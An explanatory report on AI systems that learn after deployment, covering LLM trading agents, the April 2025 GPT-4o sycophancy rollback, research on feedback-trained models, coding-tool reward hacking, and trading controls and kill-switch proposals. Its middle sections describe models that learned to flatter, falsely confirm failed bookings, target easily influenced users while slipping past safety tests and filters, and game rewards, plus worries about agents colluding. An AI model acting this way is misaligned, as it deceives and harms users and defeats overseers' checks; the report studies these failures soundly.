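Nof1's Alpha Arena made trading by language models widely known in October 2025. The company gave six leading models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrency futures on the exchange Hyperliquid, and all six used the same prompt and software. Two made a profit in the first season and four lost money.

Such a contest is weak evidence of skill, because each model has only one account over one short period. The trading platform DXRG, which has run two fleets of agents, found that luck can have a large effect. Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) report in *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* that in one pair of set-ups, identical except that their schedules differed by 15 minutes, one lost $88 and the other gained $21.

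It says even less about price impact. A common rule, which Kohli's model also uses, is that an order moves the price by roughly

daily volatility × √(order size / daily trading volume).

If an asset's daily volatility is 3% and its daily volume is $1 billion, a $10,000 order moves the price by about 0.01%, and a $100 million order moves it by almost 1%. Prices are therefore practically independent of the small account's trades, so its record can't show what would happen if thousands of larger accounts followed the same strategy.

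DXRG's first fleet came closer to testing that. From 26 February to 18 March 2026, its users put real money into 3,505 accounts that traded 12 *memecoins*, cryptocurrencies whose value rests mostly on popularity. The accounts all used the same version of the Qwen3-235B model and traded about $20 million in total. On 1 March, 1,544 accounts bought the same coin within an hour, at up to 441 purchases a minute. The accounts' holdings also became more alike over the three weeks. Only 16% of accounts finished in profit, partly because of a 2.3% fee on each trade.

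Barton and colleagues also counted 3,878 "sell cascades", in which at least ten accounts sold within ten minutes. The fleet made about 300,000 trades in 21 days, or roughly 100 every ten minutes, so ten accounts could often sell within ten minutes by coincidence. The rush into one coin is better evidence of crowding, but they do not report how far it moved the price or how much of it came from the shared model rather than from shared information.

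The second fleet shows that the software around a model can also make agents' trades more alike. Its agents traded on Hyperliquid, mostly with simulated money, and saw a list of the three assets that had risen most. They were 1.75 times as likely to choose an asset just inside the list as one just outside it. Agents based on different models could crowd into the same assets if they all read such a list.

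Simulated accounts avoid the cost of a real trial but leave out price impact, as Fayaz and colleagues acknowledge about their own simulation. Their 200 accounts gained 0.6% in seven trading days, while a fund tracking the S&P 500 gained 1.9%. *Inside the Trading Loop* (Jia, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a simulated account gained 34.5% between March and August 2026, compared with 14.4% for an S&P 500 fund. But the account ran on fixed fallback rules, so its return is not evidence that language models trade well.

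### How widely such agents trade

By late 2026, many people used AI for investment advice, but far fewer let it trade on its own. Kohli cites a March 2026 survey of 938 American investors, in which 62% used AI tools for investment decisions and 22% used them to help with portfolio decisions. These figures include people who ask a chatbot a question and then place the order themselves. In October 2026, Kohli wrote that trading flows from automated advisers of the kind in the model "do not yet exist at scale".

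The known fleets are small. DXRG's second fleet had between 91 and 117 agents active at a time, and only a small part of its trading involved real money. Firms' private use of language models is as hard to observe as their use of other trading algorithms. Language models could also affect markets before they trade on their own, if many people follow similar advice from them on the same day.

### Learning from notes and learning through training

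The language models in these experiments adapted without changes to their weights. In *Machine Spirits*, each agent saw the price history, its earlier forecasts and its last two replies. Gemini-3-Flash stopped forecasting 60 in response to this text. Ouyang and Sui's agents carried their plans and lessons from one period to the next in two text files.

An agent's notes can preserve a mistake. One agent in DXRG's second fleet opened 31 of its 32 positions under a strategy that its user had deleted, and was still citing it three weeks later. Agents that wrote to memory more often tended to earn less, although losses may have prompted them to write more.

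DXRG has also begun to update its models' weights. It trained a model on 41,203 recorded turns from its trading system, and the model's error score on an internal test fell from 119 to 96. The firm plans to use reinforcement learning on continuations of its agents' recorded decisions. If the fleet of agents becomes large enough to move the prices in those records, the model will learn from its own price impact.

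## GPT-4o in April 2025: a model trained on its users' approval

A trading model that trains on its own records can learn to treat its price impact as a good signal. A chatbot that trains on its users' ratings can go wrong in a similar way, because its replies influence those ratings. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, because the updated model flattered users and agreed with them too readily. Researchers call this fault *sycophancy*, which Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes as the single-minded pursuit of human approval. Unlike the people who attacked Tay, the users who supplied the ratings were not trying to corrupt the model.

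OpenAI explained the episode in two posts. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* came out on 29 April, and the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2025) called it "relatively thin". *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) followed on 2 May with much more detail.

### Release and withdrawal

OpenAI updates a model like GPT-4o by first training it on examples of good replies and then using reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model writes replies to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The signals cover qualities like whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The April update combined several changes, including changes to memory and fresher data. It also added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT.

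The new version did well in OpenAI's automated tests and in an *A/B test*, which gives a small group of users the new version and compares their reactions with those of users who still have the old one. Some of the staff who test each model by hand said its behaviour felt slightly off. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time. The company had to choose between the testers' impressions and the users' approval, and it released the update.

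The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached all users the next day. OpenAI later wrote that, besides flattering users, the model had fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. Users complained that it had become obsequious, according to the news article *The User Is Always… a Genius!*.

By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation), which quickly reduced the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, and the withdrawal could not undo anything they had already done on the model's advice.

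The A/B test was a weak check on this update because it measured some of the same ratings that the new reward used. If users reward flattery when they rate responses for training, they will probably reward it in a test too. The testers' unease was the only warning OpenAI reported.

### What OpenAI knew about the cause

OpenAI is less certain about what caused the flattery than about what it put into the update, which tests it ran and why it chose to release. In its April post, OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and presented the flattery as the result. In its May post, it called its explanation an early assessment. It believed that the combined changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that users' ratings had "likely" amplified the shift. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence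 of a broad effect.

Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. An example with invented numbers shows how such changes can still do harm together. Suppose a user asks about a poor business plan. The main reward is 0.8 for a candid reply and 0.5 for a flattering one, while users approve of the candid reply 50% of the time and the flattering one 90% of the time. The total reward is a weighted average of the main reward and the approval rate. Two training changes each raise the weight on approval by eight percentage points.

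| Weight on users' approval | Candid reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| 30%, before the changes | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| 38%, with either change alone | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| 46%, with both changes | 0.66 | 0.68 |

Training still favours the candid reply if only one of the changes is made, but it favours the flattering reply if both are made, even though the main reward gives each reply the same score as before.

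OpenAI could test whether something like this happened by training versions with and without the ratings reward and comparing them. Neither post reports such an experiment. The ratings may plausibly have contributed to the flattery, but OpenAI has not shown that they were the main cause.

### Pleasing users, changing them and finding the easy ones

A model's replies affect its users' reactions, which become the reward that shapes its later replies. The model can get more reward by answering better, by changing what users want or do, or by flattering only those who respond well to flattery. The reward doesn't show which of these happened, just as performative risk doesn't show whether a model learned people's tastes or steered them.

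This loop ran slowly for GPT-4o. OpenAI had released five major updates in about a year, and the model's weights stayed fixed between them, so the learner was the model together with the company that retrained it. OpenAI withdrew the flattering version before any published successor had trained on users' reactions to it. Ratings from those few days could still push a later model towards flattery if OpenAI trained on them unfiltered. OpenAI doesn't explain in either post what happened to those ratings.

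### Hidden incentives to change the data

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) showed in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* that a model trained to optimise only for the current round can still learn to steer its users if another part of the training changes. Engineers may therefore think they have prevented steering when they have not. *Auto-induced distributional shift* is a change in a system's data caused by the system's own behaviour. An incentive to cause such a shift is *hidden* if the learner behaves as if the incentive did not exist.

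In one of their tests, an agent plays a game against its own previous move. The table shows the agent's reward in each round.

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more in the current round, but it lowers the next round's reward by 1. An agent that always defects gets −0.5 a round, and one that always cooperates gets zero. Cooperation here stands for the unwanted behaviour of giving up reward now to make later rounds easier. A learner that optimises for only the current reward should defect, and in the experiments simple learners of this kind almost always did.

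The researchers then added *population-based training*, which trains many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Large populations often learned to cooperate, even though each learner still optimized only its current reward. Learners that had cooperated in earlier rounds had higher rewards when the method compared them, so it copied them.

Q-learning also revealed the incentive, without selection. In three of five runs, a Q-learning program that gave no weight to future rewards cooperated 80% to 90% of the time. It tended to repeat its moves, so it mostly received the reward for defecting twice in a row (−0.5) or cooperating twice in a row (zero), which made cooperation look better than it was.

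In another test, a learner has to guess two random numbers that both average zero, so the best guess for each is zero. But if its guess for one number exceeds 0.5, the other number will be exactly zero in the next round. A guess just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error in the current round, but if the other number normally has a variance of 1, it lowers the next round's expected squared error by 1. Population-based training again led learners to make the guess that was worse for the current round.

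Krueger and colleagues' remedy, *context swapping*, moves the learners between copies of the environment. A learner that gives up reward to improve the next round then gains no advantage in the comparison, because another learner gets that round. In both tests, swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level of simple learners. However, with only ten learners and a comparison after every round, the learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

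The remedy, context swapping, did not work well in a simulated news service, perhaps because any system there changes its users simply by showing them articles, whether or not it benefits. In the simulation, showing a user an article always increases that user's interest in similar ones, and users who dislike the top article visit less often. Population-based training improved click predictions sooner, but users' interests and the mix of users also changed faster. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of user remained. Among the more accurate systems, those trained this way caused more change than others with the same accuracy.

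A company that repeatedly keeps whichever version its users like best is also selecting from a population of models. This selection can favour versions that make users easier to please, even if no single version is trained on its long-term effects. Sycophancy could arise this way, but nothing OpenAI has published shows that it did in GPT-4o.

### Models trained on simulated approval

Five months before the GPT-4o update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested language models directly in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that its developer had already trained to be safe. Another language model played the users and rated the replies. After each batch of conversations, the researchers trained Llama on its highest- and lowest-rated replies, then collected new conversations with the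 updated version.

They studied four kinds of conversation and designed the simulated users to reward some harmful replies.

| Conversation | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|
| A user wants support for a harmful habit | Encourage the habit |
| A user asks for a booking, but the booking tool fails | Claim that the booking succeeded, or talk the user out of it |
| A user is unsure whether to try something harmful | Leave out the risks, so that more users try it |
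| A user asks about politics | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. In the booking conversations, users gave good ratings to a false confirmation because they could not see the error. In the third kind of conversation, the model raised its ratings by changing what users did. The simulated users enjoyed the harmful activity and then rated later replies more highly. Williams and colleagues concede that this set-up is unrealistic.

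Most real users would not reward encouragement to take drugs, so the researchers made only some users easy to influence and gave each user a short background description. Even when only 2% of users were easy to influence, the model learned to encourage harmful habits in that group while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It could do this even when the descriptions did not call these users gullible, as long as theirs differed from other users' in some other way.

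An example with invented approval rates shows why so small a group can matter.

| Strategy | Approval from the 98% | Approval from the 2% | Average approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest replies to everyone | 80% | 30% | 79.0% |
| Harmful replies to everyone | 10% | 90% | 11.6% |
| Harmful replies only to the 2% | 80% | 90% | 80.2% |

Targeting scores highest, but the average rises by only 1.2 percentage points. An operator watching the average would see a slight improvement, and a reviewer reading 20 random conversations would have about a two-in-three chance of seeing none from the affected group.

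Paid raters offer some protection against this kind of targeting, because a model usually has no information about the rater who will judge its reply. When users rate replies, however, the rater is the person in the conversation, whose earlier messages or stored memories may show what they like to hear.

### Why the safeguards failed

Williams and colleagues mixed standard safety examples into each round of training. Even when these made up 75% of the data, they did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. But they improved the model's scores on public tests of sycophancy and toxic language, so a developer might have thought the problem was solved.

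Those tests were poor at detecting the behaviour anyway. The most harmful models often scored about the same as the original model, and when only 2% of users were easy to influence, the difference in scores disappeared. A general test is unlikely to contain the cues that trigger the behaviour.

The researchers also had another language model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but none of the four versions they tried was best in every setting. In the booking conversations, the filter stopped the false confirmations, but the model instead learned to discourage users from booking, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination. The filter often missed this subtler behaviour. It caught most of the harm in the conversations about harmful habits and politics, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline replies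 that remained.

Larger models from another family, Gemma 2, also became more harmful after the same training. The main weakness of the evidence is that no real people took part. The experiments show what training on approval can produce if some users reward harmful replies, but not how many real users do so. They also cover conversations of only one or two exchanges, and training over longer ones was too unstable to test whether manipulation would increase.

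### Coding tools that learn from programmers

Programmers' reactions may be a better guide than ratings of a conversation, since failing code is often easy to notice. Jackson and colleagues report that Cursor's Tab model, which the company updates every couple of hours, handles over 400 million requests a day. Cursor released the version with fewer suggestions and a higher acceptance rate in September 2025, according to C# Corner's *Cursor Improves Tab Suggestions with Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

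Each five-hour cycle for the Composer coding agent uses billions of tokens (the pieces of text that language models process) from conversations with the current version. Cursor tests the new version before releasing it. In March 2026, Jackson and colleagues described an A/B test on users' real work that showed modest gains. The share of Composer's edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and delays fell by 10.3%.

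Jackson and colleagues argue that people trying to get work done are harder to fool than a benchmark, so each attempt to game the reward exposes a fault the company can fix. However, both of the cases they report exploited how Cursor calculated the reward and did not require fooling a programmer. Cursor fixed the invalid commands by counting them as failures. The excessive questions had a subtler cause. Suppose a good edit scores 1, a bad edit scores −1 and a question scores 0. An edit with a 40% chance of success is then worth −0.2 on average, so asking a question is better, however many the model has already asked. Such a reward would not stop the number of edits from falling.

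A reward based on acceptance has a similar weakness. GitHub explains in *The road to better completions* that it originally optimised its Copilot assistant for the highest possible acceptance rate, but later realised that this could favour many short, simple suggestions. A programmer may accept a closing bracket every time, but it saves only one keystroke. GitHub also began to optimise for the number of characters that programmers accept and keep, and this measure rose by 20%.

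Waiting to see which responses people keep can also partly reduce flattery. In April 2025, OpenAI promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. But a reward that takes a week to observe comes too late for an update five hours later, and a programmer may keep faulty code for months before noticing the fault.

Frequent updates keep the training data fresh. Jackson and colleagues warn that training on data from older versions makes it easier to push a behaviour beyond the point where it helps. But when updates are frequent, a fault can pass through many versions before anyone notices it. GPT-4o's withdrawal began four days after its release began, which would be long enough for about 19 updates on a five-hour cycle.

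### How common this training was by late 2026

Training on live reactions every few hours still seems uncommon. Jackson and colleagues called their approach to Tab unusual in 2025, when most other providers used fixed datasets or paid raters and released a new model every few months. *How we teach AI models*, an essay on current practice, says that deployed models do not keep getting smarter by themselves. According to Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?*, most failures of AI agents lead to support tickets, prompt changes or separate debugging sessions. A conference summary from AI Engineer (2026) describes the training signal in real interactions as mostly unused.

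Another talk at AI Engineer describes ways of updating a model, ranging from training on a single collection of logs, through daily batches, to serving users and training at the same time, which the speaker calls the "holy grail". OpenAI's occasional updates fall near the slow end of this range, but they also use people's reactions. Training on approval is therefore more widespread than rapid updating, and GPT-4o shows that it can go wrong even when updates are infrequent.

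The rapid method has spread somewhat. *RL in Real Life*, from the investment firm Greylock, names Cognition, another maker of coding tools, as an early adopter alongside Cursor. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* gives developers open-source instructions for building a similar loop from accepted and rejected code suggestions. Code completion suits the method because large numbers of programmers respond within seconds.

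Other uses are harder. A model must learn from new experience without losing older abilities, a problem known as *continual learning*. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* quotes the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas predicting that 2026 would bring a satisfying solution. In June 2026, *CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) was still proposing ways for deployed agents to learn continually. Will Brown (2026), who works on reinforcement learning, wrote in July that training directly in production "doesn't really work outside of narrow settings". He recommended building realistic practice tasks from logs and training on those.

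These are the views of people in the industry, not survey results, and companies often keep their training methods private. Even for Cursor, it is unclear whether the five-hour cycle has continued. SpaceX completed its purchase of the company in August 2026 (Cursor, 2026), and the product became Grok Build in November, according to *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (Bonifacic, 2026).

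## Trading limits, halts and the Bank of England's 2026 proposals

Trading firms have to test and limit their software and be able to stop it at once, whereas a maker of coding tools can release a new version every five hours without asking a regulator. Most of the trading rules date from after the flash crash of May 2010, and they were largely written for programs that change only when a programmer changes them.

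### Controls at the broker, the firm and the exchange

Firms in the United States reach an exchange through a broker, unless they are brokers themselves. The SEC's market access rule, adopted in November 2010, requires the broker's systems to check every order before it reaches the exchange. The systems must reject orders that would take the customer over a preset credit or capital limit, and orders that look like mistakes because of their price or size or because they repeat an earlier order.

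The European Union's technical standard RTS 6, which has applied since January 2018, covers the firm that runs the trading program. The firm must test the program away from the live market, introduce it with limits on its trading, and reassess it every year. One of the yearly tests uses twice the firm's highest message and trading volumes from the past six months. Staff must watch the program in real time, with alerts that arrive within five seconds. The firm also needs a *kill switch*, a control that immediately stops one system and cancels its open orders. A separate automatic limit disables a strategy that has repeated itself a set number of times, until a staff member turns it back on.

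American exchanges restrict prices as well. A large company's shares can normally trade only within 5% of their average price over the previous five minutes. If quotes stay at the edge of this band for 15 seconds, trading in the shares stops for five minutes. Before 3:25 p.m., a market-wide circuit breaker stops all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% from the previous day's close, and again if the fall reaches 13%. A 20% fall at any time closes the market for the day.

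### One faulty program and the controls it meets

Suppose a faulty program buys 500 shares at about $50 each, 20 times a second. Each order is worth only $25,000, so no check on the size of single orders will catch it, but the orders total $500,000 a second. The table uses invented limits to show how much the program buys if only one control works.

| Control | When it stops the program | Shares bought |
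|---|---|---|
| Broker's exposure limit of $20 million | 40 seconds | $20 million |
| Firm's automatic limit of 1,000 repeats | 50 seconds | $25 million |
| Alert after 5 seconds, kill switch 2 minutes later | 125 seconds | $62.5 million |

The kill switch cancels unfilled orders, but the firm keeps the $62.5 million of shares it has already bought. If it paid 2% too much for them on average, it has lost about $1.2 million.

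Whether the exchange's price band helps depends on how fast the price rises. A 5% jump within a minute would hit the band. But a price that rises 1% a minute stays only about 2.5% above its five-minute average, so it can rise by a third in half an hour without touching the band. The market-wide breaker would not react, because it responds only to falls in the index.

In the best-known real case, the controls at the American broker Knight Capital failed. Starting on 27 July 2012, Knight installed new code in stages but missed one of its eight servers. That server still held an old function, which new orders reactivated on 1 August. While handling 212 customer orders, Knight made more than 4 million trades in 45 minutes, and it lost over $460 million. According to the SEC's 2013 order against Knight, the account where the shares piled up had a limit of $2 million, but no automatic control enforced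 it. Staff trying to fix the problem removed the new code from the other seven servers, which spread the fault to them. Knight's program did not learn, so the engineers were at least looking for a fault in code that changed only when they changed it.

### When an update needs a new test

RTS 6 requires new tests before a "substantial update", and a person designated by senior management must review any material change to the live system. An online learner changes when its weights or notes change, even if nobody edits its code. If a firm doesn't count these changes as updates, its test results will soon be out of date. Counting every one would mean testing about 1,750 versions a year on a five-hour update cycle.

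A firm could instead run each version on the same recorded market days and count an update as substantial if the orders change by more than, say, 10%. It would have to compare each version with the last one that staff tested fully. If it compared each version only with its predecessor, a program whose orders grew by 2% with each update would never reach the threshold, but after 50 updates its orders would be 2.7 times as large. The test also wouldn't detect a growing price impact, because recorded prices don't respond to the program's orders.

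A broker's limit is more robust, because it applies to an order no matter how the program decided to send it. But the program can adapt to the limit. If a blocked order counts as neither a profit nor a loss, it scores better than an order that loses money. Cursor's Composer learned to issue invalid commands for a similar reason. The program may also learn that ten orders of $100,000 get through when a single order of $1 million would be blocked. A limit on total exposure is harder to avoid, since the small orders add up to the same amount.

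### What a learner keeps after a halt

Stopping a program from trading does not remove the effects of its earlier orders from its data. Suppose a program's buying pushes a share price from $50 to $52.50, at an average purchase price of $51.25, and the exchange then pauses trading. The program has gained 2.4% at the last price. When trading resumes at $50, the gain becomes a loss of the same size. If the training data end at the pause, or if the firm discards data from the disturbed period that followed, the program learns only from the gain.

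Before restarting a learner, the firm would therefore need to restore the weights and notes from before the fault. It could then keep the whole episode in the training data, including the reversal, or leave all of it out. Leaving it out is simpler, but then the program learns nothing from an expensive mistake.

A learner can draw the wrong lesson from a halt even when the halt works. In 2010 the E-mini began to recover right after its five-second pause, so a learner with that day in its data might conclude that buying after a halt is profitable. The American market-wide breaker tripped four times in ten days at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, according to an MIT Sloan article reproduced on Longterm Wiki. But on three of those four days the S&P 500 closed more than 7% down, below the level that had triggered the halt. Such halts are rare, so a learner has very few examples to learn from.

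### Selling before the halt arrives

An approaching halt can also speed up selling, which economists call the *magnet effect*. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) explains it with a model in which optimistic investors borrow to hold more shares. They can sell some of these shares as prices fall while the market is open, but must keep them all during a halt.

A fund with $100 of shares and $80 of debt would have nothing left if the market reopened 20% lower. If a circuit breaker halts trading at a 7% fall, the fund therefore has a reason to sell when the market is down 6%. The buyers are more pessimistic investors, who pay less, so prices fall faster as the threshold gets closer. In the model, the circuit breaker makes prices more volatile and increases the chance that they reach the threshold.

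China had a similar experience in January 2016, when a new rule paused share trading for 15 minutes after a fall of 5% and closed the market after a fall of 7%. On 7 January the market closed less than half an hour after opening, including the pause, and regulators suspended the rule that day. Bad news may explain much of the selling, but the thresholds were also very close together. The American thresholds are further apart, and a working group of exchanges and market participants concluded in 2021 that the four halts of March 2020 had worked as intended.

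Adaptive agents could strengthen the magnet effect. If selling at a fall of 6% has been profitable, more agents will do it, and prices will start to drop faster at that point. Selling at 5% will then look more profitable in the new data. There is no record of this so far, and market-wide halts are rare, which would slow such learning.

### Faults that many firms share

Most of these controls rely on firms failing independently. If 50 firms each have an exposure limit of $20 million, together they can buy $1 billion of the same shares without breaking a rule. RTS 6 requires each firm to run a yearly test at double its own volumes, but not to simulate its competitors making the same mistake.

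Kill switches can make the effects of a shared fault worse, because they cancel useful orders too. Suppose 20 market makers each offer to buy 1,000 shares. If one of them switches off its program, orders for 19,000 shares remain. If 12 of them use the same faulty model and all switch it off, orders for only 8,000 shares remain, which is too few to fill a sale of 10,000.

Price bands and market-wide breakers respond to prices whatever the cause, so they do not depend on failures being independent. But many bands acting at once can interfere with one another. On 24 August 2015, American exchanges paused trading almost 1,300 times in 471 shares and exchange-traded funds. Arbitrageurs normally keep a fund's price close to the value of the shares it holds, but they struggled to do so while trading in many of these securities kept stopping.

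### How the Bank of England's position changed

Britain kept a version of RTS 6 when it left the EU. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee (FPC), which looks for risks to the financial system as a whole, has been considering whether controls on single firms are enough. In a speech titled *Monsters in the deep?* (Hall, 2024), Jonathan Hall, an external member of the committee, gave his personal view of how AI models could threaten financial stability. According to Global Trading's report on the speech, also titled *Monsters in the deep?*, Hall wanted trading algorithms to have internal stop limits and human oversight, including a kill switch. A manager who chose a complex model over a simpler one would be responsible for any resulting harm.

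In April 2025, the FPC warned in the Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* that firms using the same few models or data sets might take similar positions, which would make forced sales worse in a crisis. An autonomous model might also learn that it profits from market stress and act to make stress more likely, or learn to collude without its manager's knowledge. Such collusion has arisen among Dou and colleagues' trading agents, although only in a simulated market.

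The paper also described ways AI could make markets safer. Better risk management might leave fewer borrowers exposed to sudden price moves, and more personalised investment products might make portfolios less alike. At the time, trading firms and hedge funds mostly ran neural networks as rules-based systems with a person involved. Many markets had too little good data to train an autonomous trader. The FPC chose to monitor developments and noted that its existing work on leverage outside the banks might need to change if AI made firms' behaviour more alike.

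In October 2025 Hall told Parliament's Treasury Committee that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at the time, as Les Commons reported in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*. Hall mentioned herding as a possible future risk. In January 2026 the committee criticised the authorities for waiting to see what happened, according to Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* (2026).

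Sarah Breeden, the deputy governor for financial stability, rejected that criticism in a letter of 1 April, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (Breeden, 2026). She maintained that firms were not yet using advanced AI in a way that presented systemic risk, but expected the risks to grow, perhaps rapidly. The FPC had asked for further work on agents in payments and financial markets. Breeden also agreed with the MPs that stress tests would be useful, and described work on scenarios for AI investment and adoption.

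In *Agents of change*, a speech of 30 June, Breeden (2026) asked whether authorities could observe and contain the combined behaviour of many models. One possible safeguard, similar to a circuit breaker or kill switch, would "limit or stop trading market-wide if faulty AI models cause market meltdown". Breeden raised this as a subject for research and did not propose a rule. Another idea was to include public policy aims in the goals that firms give their agents.

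On 30 September, *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation* (Popowicz, 2026) reported that the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, wanted an AI kill switch before regulation arrived. In November, Hall warned that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity, according to *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026). Hall had named herding as a possible risk a year earlier, so this was mainly a change of emphasis.

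The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, cited recent incidents that showed how hard it is to control both single agents and groups of them. It also described a current case of crowding that did not depend on AI. Hedge funds with similar, heavily leveraged strategies were active in many government bond markets, and their sales seem to have helped push up French borrowing costs. The effects on other markets, including British government bonds, were limited.

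Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that the FPC thought agents still had limited use in systemically important functions. The committee wanted safeguards to increase as agents gained authority. It also recognised that agents could together cause problems even when each did what its owner intended.

A survey that the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority published in October shows how much authority firms had given their agents.

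| Use of agents | Share of firms answering the full survey |
|---|---|
| Supporting decisions that people control | 80% |
| Acting within defined restrictions | 46% |
| Acting with conditional autonomy | 22% |
| Acting with broad autonomy | 2% |

The figures cover financial services in general, so they do not show how many agents trade. They also count firms, so they cannot be compared directly with the Bank's 2024 survey, in which 2% of AI uses were fully autonomous. Even a small number of firms could matter if they trade heavily in the same market.

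### Research on herding

The Bank's main test of these ideas is Project Logos, which it runs with the Bundesbank (Germany's central bank) and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own. The BIS announced the project on 4 June (*Project Logos*, 2026). Agents based on language models will manage portfolios in a simulated market. Researchers will compare them with managers that follow fixed rules, looking at how the agents interpret information, divide their money and respond to constraints over time.

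BIS's summary sheet, *Project Logos*, adds that the researchers will look for causes of similar behaviour, test whether it amplifies stress, and try interventions. The project was still under way in November, so it cannot yet support a particular rule. Its results may depend heavily on the choice of models, since some models in *Machine Spirits* were steady when trading with copies of themselves but joined bubbles in mixed markets. A test with one kind of agent could therefore miss the herding that the researchers are looking for.

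### What a market-wide kill switch would have to do

A circuit breaker stops everyone from trading. A kill switch for AI agents alone would let other investors continue, but it would stop the agents from buying as well as selling. Suppose that traders want to sell 100 units and buy 80.

| | Sell orders | Buy orders | Excess selling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the switch | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| After, if agents placed 70 sell and 50 buy orders | 30 | 30 | 0 |
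| After, if agents placed 40 sell and 50 buy orders | 60 | 30 | 30 |

The switch helps only if the agents are selling more than they are buying, so its operator would need to know within seconds whether they are. EU rules already make firms label algorithmic orders and identify the algorithm, but the label does not show whether two firms' algorithms rely on the same language model. Business Quarter reports that financial institutions will also need to establish which system started a transaction, for whom, and with what authority.

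Having a person approve each order would not solve the problem. The faulty program in the earlier example sends 1,200 orders a minute. A person who takes ten seconds to check an order can approve six a minute, so the firm would need 200 people for that one program. Breeden doubts that people can realistically be involved in every action an agent takes, and suggests that firms may need more sophisticated ways of assigning responsibility. People can still set the limits, decide when to stop a program, and approve its return to trading.

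*Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?* (2025), a post on the Bank's staff blog, Bank Underground, suggests another kind of switch, which would cut agents off from payment networks such as Visa and SWIFT. Agents that depend on these networks could do little without them. This could work well for an agent that shops or moves money. But in a securities market, payment follows the trade, so cutting off a trading agent could leave its counterparties unpaid for trades it has already made.

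### What stricter controls could cost

Automated trading has made ordinary trading cheaper. In *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?*, Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld (2011) studied a 2003 change at the New York Stock Exchange, which began publishing its quotes automatically for some shares earlier than for others. The change helped algorithms, and for large companies' shares, more algorithmic trading led to narrower spreads and less adverse selection. The study predates today's agents and offers little evidence about crises, but it suggests that a rule that drove automated traders away would make trading more expensive on ordinary days.

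A speaker at an Atlanta Fed (2026) policy session argued that AI could help investors share risk and lower companies' cost of capital by making financial information cheaper to produce.

Many firms also see little need for new rules. When the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority asked for views in 2022, many respondents saw no regulatory barriers to using AI responsibly, according to Breeden's letter. Firms have since welcomed the Bank's approach of applying the same rules whatever the technology. In the United States, trading firms resisted a 2015 CFTC proposal that would have let officials inspect their source code without a subpoena, and the CFTC withdrew it in 2020. Such access would reveal less about a learning program, because much of its behaviour depends on its weights and notes.

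Halts can also move selling to other markets. Suppose a fund must raise $10 million and would normally sell equal amounts of American and British shares. If American trading stops, it has to sell all $10 million in London. A market-wide switch in one country would therefore work better if authorities elsewhere knew about it in advance. Breeden's speech calls for that kind of preparation before a crisis.

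International bodies have so far concentrated on risk management inside firms. The Financial Stability Board, chaired by Bailey, coordinates financial regulators internationally. In June 2026 it consulted on 12 sound practices for adopting AI, whose topics include management oversight, model governance, testing and incident management, according to Business Quarter. These could prevent many failures at individual firms, but a firm that follows all 12 may still hold the same positions as its competitors. When the International Monetary Fund asked market participants about generative AI in 2024, they named herding and market concentration as the top risk.

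The Financial Stability Board has also consulted on publishing more information about total market positions. That would address a problem fund managers faced in August 2007, when they could not see how many others held the same shares. Adaptive agents could read the published positions too, and some might learn to sell as soon as a trade looked crowded.

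## Rules for systems that keep learning after approval

A firm can test a trading program on recorded market days before letting it place real orders. But recorded prices do not react to the program's orders, so the test leaves out the program's influence on prices. An approval based on such a test also fails to account for this influence, which matters more if the program keeps learning after approval.

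### What recorded data cannot show

*Algometrics* (Schmitt, 2026) analyses this problem for forecasts that move markets. A forecast's *historical risk* is its average error when nobody acts on it, and its *deployment risk* is its average error when traders do. The main result is that a firm cannot determine deployment risk from historical data alone, no matter how much it collects.

The proof needs only one equation:

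return = μ + βA + noise,

where μ is the return that past data predict, A is the size of the order, and β is the effect of each unit ordered. In the historical data the program placed no orders, so A is zero and β drops out. Markets with very different values of β therefore leave identical records.

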